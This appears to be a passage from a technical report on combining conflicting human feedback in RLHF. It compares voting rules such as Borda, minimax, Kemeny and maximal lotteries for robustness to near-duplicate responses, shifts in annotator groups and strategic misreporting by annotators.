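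That explanation fits the moral task better than the factual ones. One small model needed 4.9 orders to compare city populations, where only one order is correct and values cannot conflict. The extra orders probably reflect systematic mistakes, such as confusing fame with size. The method also became less reliable with five orders in tests on artificial data. The study is strong evidence that some inconsistency is not independent noise, but weaker evidence that the separate orders represent coherent values.

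### When removing a cycle erases disagreement

Repeating a judge's comparisons separates noise from conflict, just as adding annotators does. Suppose a judge has one true order for three responses and makes independent mistakes 10% of the time. Comparing each pair once produces a cycle 9% of the time, but taking the majority of five comparisons per pair lowers the rate to below 1%. If the judge's answers instead follow the medical majorities of 65%, 75% and 60%, going from one comparison to five raises the cycle rate from 33% to 48%.

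Developers should also test each principle separately, as they would each group. A cycle that appears only after the principles are combined comes from the constitution. If a cycle under one principle disappears when the comparisons are repeated, it was noise, and deleting the weakest verdict does little harm. If it persists, the principle may be vague enough for the model to read it in several ways, or the model may have a consistent bias on some pairs. Developers then have to examine the wording and the verdicts, because deleting a verdict would only hide the problem.

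Deleting a verdict overrules the principles that voted for it and leaves no record of this. In the medical example, deleting C over A overrules honesty and harmlessness, deleting A over B overrules helpfulness and harmlessness, and deleting B over C overrules helpfulness and honesty. A developer who still deletes verdicts should save each one with the votes of the individual principles, so that someone can check whether the deletions repeatedly overrule the same principle.

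## Checking whether the result survives small changes

Developers who have chosen a rule still need to check that its outcome does not depend on chance features of the data. The first three checks below need only the existing comparisons, and the last needs new ones. All four assume that annotators have compared every pair, because a missing pair can decide the winner by itself.

### Adding a near-duplicate

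Suppose the language model also wrote B′, a paraphrase of B. Everyone ranks the two versions next to each other, and each group splits evenly over which is better. B′ gives the developers no new information about what people want. But A now has 65% support against two responses instead of one, so its Borda count rises from 1.05 to 1.70. B gains only 0.50, from its tie with B′, and reaches 1.60. Adding the paraphrase therefore moves B out of first place, and with a KL penalty of 0.01, the trained model would go from nearly always giving B to nearly always giving A.

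Developers can run this test on the matrix of majorities by copying each response in turn. The percentages in the table are for a response and its copy combined.

| Rule | No copy | Copy of A | Copy of B | Copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | B | A | A | B |
| Copeland | Tie | C | A | B |
| Kemeny | A | A | A | B |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze | A | A | A | A |
| Maximal lottery | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | Same | Same | Same |
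| Proportional method of Kim and colleagues | A 40%, B 35%, C 25% | A 57%, B 25%, C 18% | A 30%, B 52%, C 19% | A 32%, B 28%, C 40% |

Under the Copeland rule, copying a response elects whichever response beats it, because that rival gets an extra win. Kemeny's rule fails when the model copies C, because putting A first then overrules the 20-point leads that C and its copy each have over A, whereas putting B first overrules only A's 30-point lead over B.

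Tideman designed ranked pairs to meet this requirement, called independence of clones, and the Schulze method also meets it. Minimax meets it in this example but not in every case. Suppose the model writes three versions of A that form their own cycle, with each version losing to another by a two-thirds majority. Every version's worst defeat is then 67%, while B's is 65%, so minimax picks B.

Near-duplicates are common because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, a language model concentrates its probability on a few kinds of answer and writes each in many forms, reordering the explanation or changing the wording. The number of versions of an answer therefore reflects sampling and filtering as well as human preference. Developers can merge exact copies, but it is harder to decide when two paraphrases are the same answer.

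### Reweighting the loss

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define the property a reward model should have. If a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two must get nearly the same score, and no existing score may change by more than a chosen small amount. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit, with a penalty on large scores, lacks this property. Their remedy gives each response y a weight w(y) and minimises

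−Σ w(y) w(z) P(y beats z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²,

where the first sum covers all pairs in both orders and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The weight w(y) is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other response in the data. Suppose the space is a unit square and the data contain responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) reduces the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third response and its copy share the remaining 0.42. With a closer copy, their combined weight would be nearer to the original 0.375.

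In the medical example, if A, B and C have equal weights and B shares its weight with B′, the weighted fit puts B first again. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss has the required property if each annotator's rewards change gradually as the response changes.

The method replaces one arbitrary choice with a more visible one, because the weights depend on how the developers represent responses and measure distance. If A and B sit at the corners with weight 0.375 and C at the corner with weight 0.25, the weighted fit chooses A. If B and C swap places, it chooses B. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that the guarantee holds only for a fixed geometry, so developers still have to specify when responses count as close.

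Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. The researchers trained neural networks on two datasets, one of which included extra near-copies. Under the standard loss, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward without the copies, and descriptions about art had the highest with them. Under the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed. The experiment shows that the failure can occur in a neural reward model but, as they acknowledge, not how often it occurs, because they added the copies on purpose and used simulated annotators.

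### Copies and the maximal lottery

Maura-Rivero and colleagues list resistance to clones as an advantage of the maximal lottery. If an exact copy of B is added, the lottery still gives the two versions 20% in total, which it may split in any way. Halpern and colleagues add that an approximate copy can change the lottery, no matter how close it is to the original. If people prefer B′ to B by 51% to 49% and the two do equally well against A and C, the whole 20% goes to B′.

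This sensitivity is mostly harmless because it concerns which wording the model uses. As a near-copy gets closer to the original answer, their combined probability approaches one that a maximal lottery could have given the original before the copy was added. If there was only one maximal lottery, as in the medical example, this probability hardly changes. It can change a lot if two different answers were exactly tied, because a slightly better wording of one of them then gets all the probability.

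### Resampling annotators and shifting the group weights

The second check tests whether the outcome depends on who happened to take part. Developers draw a new panel at random from the existing annotators, allowing repeats, apply the rule again, and do this perhaps a thousand times. They should draw people rather than individual votes, so that each person's answers stay together. If the winner keeps changing, the data do not support a single winner.

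Developers also need to vary the group shares, because these are often estimates. The medical cycle survives large changes in the shares. It ends if one group reaches half of the population, which would require group 1 to grow by 10 percentage points, group 2 by 15 or group 3 by 25. If groups 1 and 2 keep their relative sizes, group 3 can shrink from 25% to about 6% before the cycle ends.

The outcomes of the rules are much less durable than the cycle. Each column gives the shares of groups 1, 2 and 3.

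| Rule | 40, 35, 25 | 37, 38, 25 | 40, 33, 27 | 51, 29, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | B | B | A | A |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze, Kemeny | A | B | A | A |
| Copeland | Tie | Tie | Tie | A |
| Maximal lottery | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | A 50%, B 26%, C 24% | A 46%, B 20%, C 34% | A 100% |
| Random person's favourite | A 40%, B 35%, C 25% | A 37%, B 38%, C 25% | A 40%, B 33%, C 27% | A 51%, B 29%, C 20% |

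In this example, Borda ranks B above A only while group 2 is larger than a third of the population, so B loses first place if group 2 shrinks by 1.7 percentage points. Minimax and the three rules that agree with it choose the favourite of the largest group, because that response faces the smallest opposing majority. They switch from A to B if slightly more than 2.5 points move from group 1 to group 2.

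The lottery changes gradually while the cycle lasts, but jumps where the cycle ends. During the cycle, a one-point change in a group's share moves a probability by two points. If group 1 grows while the other two keep their relative sizes, the lottery approaches A 58% and C 42% as group 1 nears half of the population, then becomes A 100% once group 1 passes half. Only the last row changes smoothly throughout.

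Margins this small require large panels. With 150 annotators drawn at random, minimax picks the wrong winner in roughly a quarter of samples, and Borda does so slightly more often. To pick the right winner 95% of the time, Borda needs about 2,200 annotators and minimax about 800. Recruiting groups in proportion to their shares helps, as it does in the cycle test, but it cannot correct errors in the shares. For welfare rules, developers should also check whether rescaling one group's scores changes the result.

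Choosing whose answers to keep can matter as much as sampling. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* analysed two feedback datasets and found that leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Chance probably explains some of the reversals, because removing people shrinks the panel, but the paper reports that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. A developer who filters annotators should therefore run the chosen rule on the data both with and without the excluded annotators.

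### Strategic answers

So far, this report has assumed that annotators answer honestly. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, limits which rules can ensure this. It applies when there are at least three responses, people may rank them in any order, and the rule always returns one response. If every response can win under some set of rankings, and nobody can ever gain by misreporting their own, the rule must always choose the same person's favourite.

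The medical example is easy to manipulate. The Borda count chooses B, which group 3 ranks last. If group 3 reports A over C over B instead of its true ranking, C over A over B, then A's Borda count rises to 1.30 against 1.10 for B, and group 3 gets its second choice. This works even if only slightly more than a fifth of the group's members misreport.

Group 1 would also like A to win, but if all its members move B to last place by reporting A over C over B, then C, their last choice, wins with 1.25. A wins only if between an eighth and a half of the group reports this order.

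Rules based on pairwise majorities are no safer from false reports. Minimax chooses A, which group 2 ranks last. If group 2 instead reports C over B over A, C beats both rivals with 60%, and every Condorcet-consistent rule chooses it. The same false report makes the maximal lottery choose C with certainty instead of mixing, which raises group 2's average from 0.70 to 1 on the earlier scale of 2, 1 and 0 points. It also removes the cycle from the data, so developers would see a convincing Condorcet winner even though the true preferences have none.

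To test whether a rule rewards misreporting, developers can replace each group's ranking with each of the five others, rerun the rule and see whether the group gets a result it truly prefers. They should repeat this with only part of each group misreporting. The test shows whether a group could gain by misreporting, not whether it actually does so. An annotator who sees a few pairs and does not know the rule or the other votes has little chance of manipulating the result, but organised stakeholders who know how the developers will count their answers have a much better chance.

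### What strategy-proof training costs

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, presents single-peaked preferences as one way around the theorem. If the responses lie on a line, the rule can choose the middle person's favourite. Someone whose favourite is to the left of that choice cannot move it by claiming a position further left, and claiming one to the right can only move it further away. The medical groups do not fit on a line, so this remedy is unavailable there.

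Another remedy is to draw a person at random and give their favourite. Gibbard showed in 1977 that, among rules that may use chance but must respect a unanimous first choice, only rules of this kind are strategy-proof, though they need not give each person an equal chance of being drawn. With this rule, group 2's lie would lower the group's average from 0.95 to 0.60. However, the model would never give a compromise such as E, the short summary that everyone ranked second or third.

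Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study annotators who try to influence the trained policy. In one of their examples, annotator 1 cares only about one feature of a response and annotator 2 only about another. The first response scores ½ on both features, and the second scores ¾ on annotator 1's feature and 0 on annotator 2's. With honest feedback, a method that maximises total reward chooses the first response, which has a total of 1 against ¾ for the second. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike annotator 2's feature, the method chooses the second response, so annotator 1 gains ¼ in reward and annotator 2 loses ½. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic annotator can make the result of such a method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that MaxMin-RLHF, the method described earlier that optimises for the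 worst-off, is not strategy-proof.

A strategy-proof method, which prevents manipulation entirely, also cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average reward with k annotators. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one annotator, whom all the others may oppose, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be nearly worthless. This bound describes the worst case, and more data does not improve it.

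Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept a small incentive to misreport. Their method works as follows:

1. Fit a separate set of reward weights for each annotator, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators, so that exaggerating a weight that is already above the median does not move it.
3. Score each policy by the worst result that the margins of error allow, and choose the policy with the highest score.

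The most an annotator can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. The method also approaches the best average reward as the number of annotators and the number of comparisons per annotator both increase.

These guarantees depend on the strong assumptions that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the model can adjust its average level of each feature independently of the others, and that the median is close to the average. The last assumption fails if, for example, 60% of people slightly favour direct advice and 40% strongly oppose it, because the median follows the 60% however many annotators take part. Part of the error bound also grows with k√(d/n), so with four times as many annotators, each must make 16 times as many comparisons to keep that part constant.

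*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* reaches a more favourable conclusion. It considers a model that chooses between only two responses at a time, and assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features. Under these assumptions, holding a separate vote on each pair is strategy-proof. So is letting a randomly drawn person decide, and a single model can reproduce that lottery's average effect. The paper also proves that ordinary pooled training becomes strategy-proof when annotators always choose the response they prefer.

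The two results are compatible because the second avoids the conditions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. With two options, a person can do no better than vote for the one they prefer. The second result also assumes that the model keeps the fitted choice probabilities, whereas strong optimisation concentrates probability on the top response. It therefore doesn't protect against strategic voting when a model has to settle on one of A, B and C.

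The worst-case welfare loss from random drawing is still unbounded, because a small group may care intensely about something that nearly everyone else mildly opposes. On four real datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and preferences over language-model responses, the loss compared with the best average welfare was limited. This is encouraging for rules that choose a random person, but the researchers applied each rule to people's recorded choices, so the results don't show what would happen if people tried to manipulate it.

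Developers can also pay people to answer honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists payment schemes for cases where nobody can check the truth. They pay each person based on how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest pays two people when they agree. That suits questions with a correct answer, but on the medical question it would reward people in the minority for copying the majority. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

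### Repeating the collection

The last check is to ask again after some weeks or months. Where a majority is narrow, a fresh sample can reverse it even if nobody has changed their mind. With two separate random samples of 151 people, the chance that their majorities point in opposite directions is:

| True majority | Chance that the two samples disagree |
|---|---|
| 51% | 48% |
| 55% | 19% |
| 60% | 1% |

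Response 4 was only a narrow Condorcet winner in the first section, so it could easily lose that position if the feedback were collected again. The medical cycle should reappear, because its weakest majority is 60%, but its Borda winner may change.

People also change their answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question at different times were nearly unrelated. The paper uses the term "non-attitudes" for answers with no real opinion behind them, and recommends repeating items across sessions to detect them. The second round should therefore include some people from the first. If their answers change, their preferences were weak. If their answers stay the same but the new recruits answer differently, the first panel was unrepresentative or the population has changed.

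Part of the second round should use different wording. People choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" instead of the equivalent "10% mortality rate", and response B in the medical example consists largely of such figures. A majority that depends on the phrasing is a weak basis for training. Consistency is also limited as evidence, because an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring" will pass every repeat test without answering the question the developers meant to ask.

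### The rules and the four senses of stability

No single response is majority-stable in a cycle, so the first column shows whether the rule picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. The third column uses the medical example to cover copies of responses and changes in group shares. The last column applies when developers turn the chosen ranking or mix into a fixed training target, except where the table names a method that trains differently.

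| Rule | Majority-stable when possible | Well-defined | Robust | Convergent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, or the standard Bradley-Terry fit | Not always | Yes, apart from ties | No: one copy or a shift of 1.7 points changes the winner | Yes |
| Clone-weighted Bradley-Terry | Not always | Yes, once the developers fix the distances | To copies, but not to small shifts | Yes |
| Copeland, or majority-vote labels | Yes | Ties in a three-way cycle | Not to copies; the tie survives shifts of up to 10 points | Yes |
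| Minimax | Yes | Yes, apart from ties | To most copies; a shift of just over 2.5 points changes the winner | Yes |
| Ranked pairs and Schulze | Yes | Yes, apart from ties | To copies; a shift of just over 2.5 points changes the winner | Yes |
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes, apart from ties | Not to copies; a shift of just over 2.5 points changes the winner | Not guaranteed with the Soft Kemeny loss |
| Maximal lottery, or Nash learning | Yes | Yes; unique without ties | To copies; changes gradually until the cycle ends, then jumps | Can circle without a penalty or averaging |
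| Weighted sum of group scores | Not always | Yes, apart from ties | To copies if the scores stay fixed, but not to small shifts or rescaling | Yes |
| Random person's favourite | No | Yes | To copies and small shifts | Yes |
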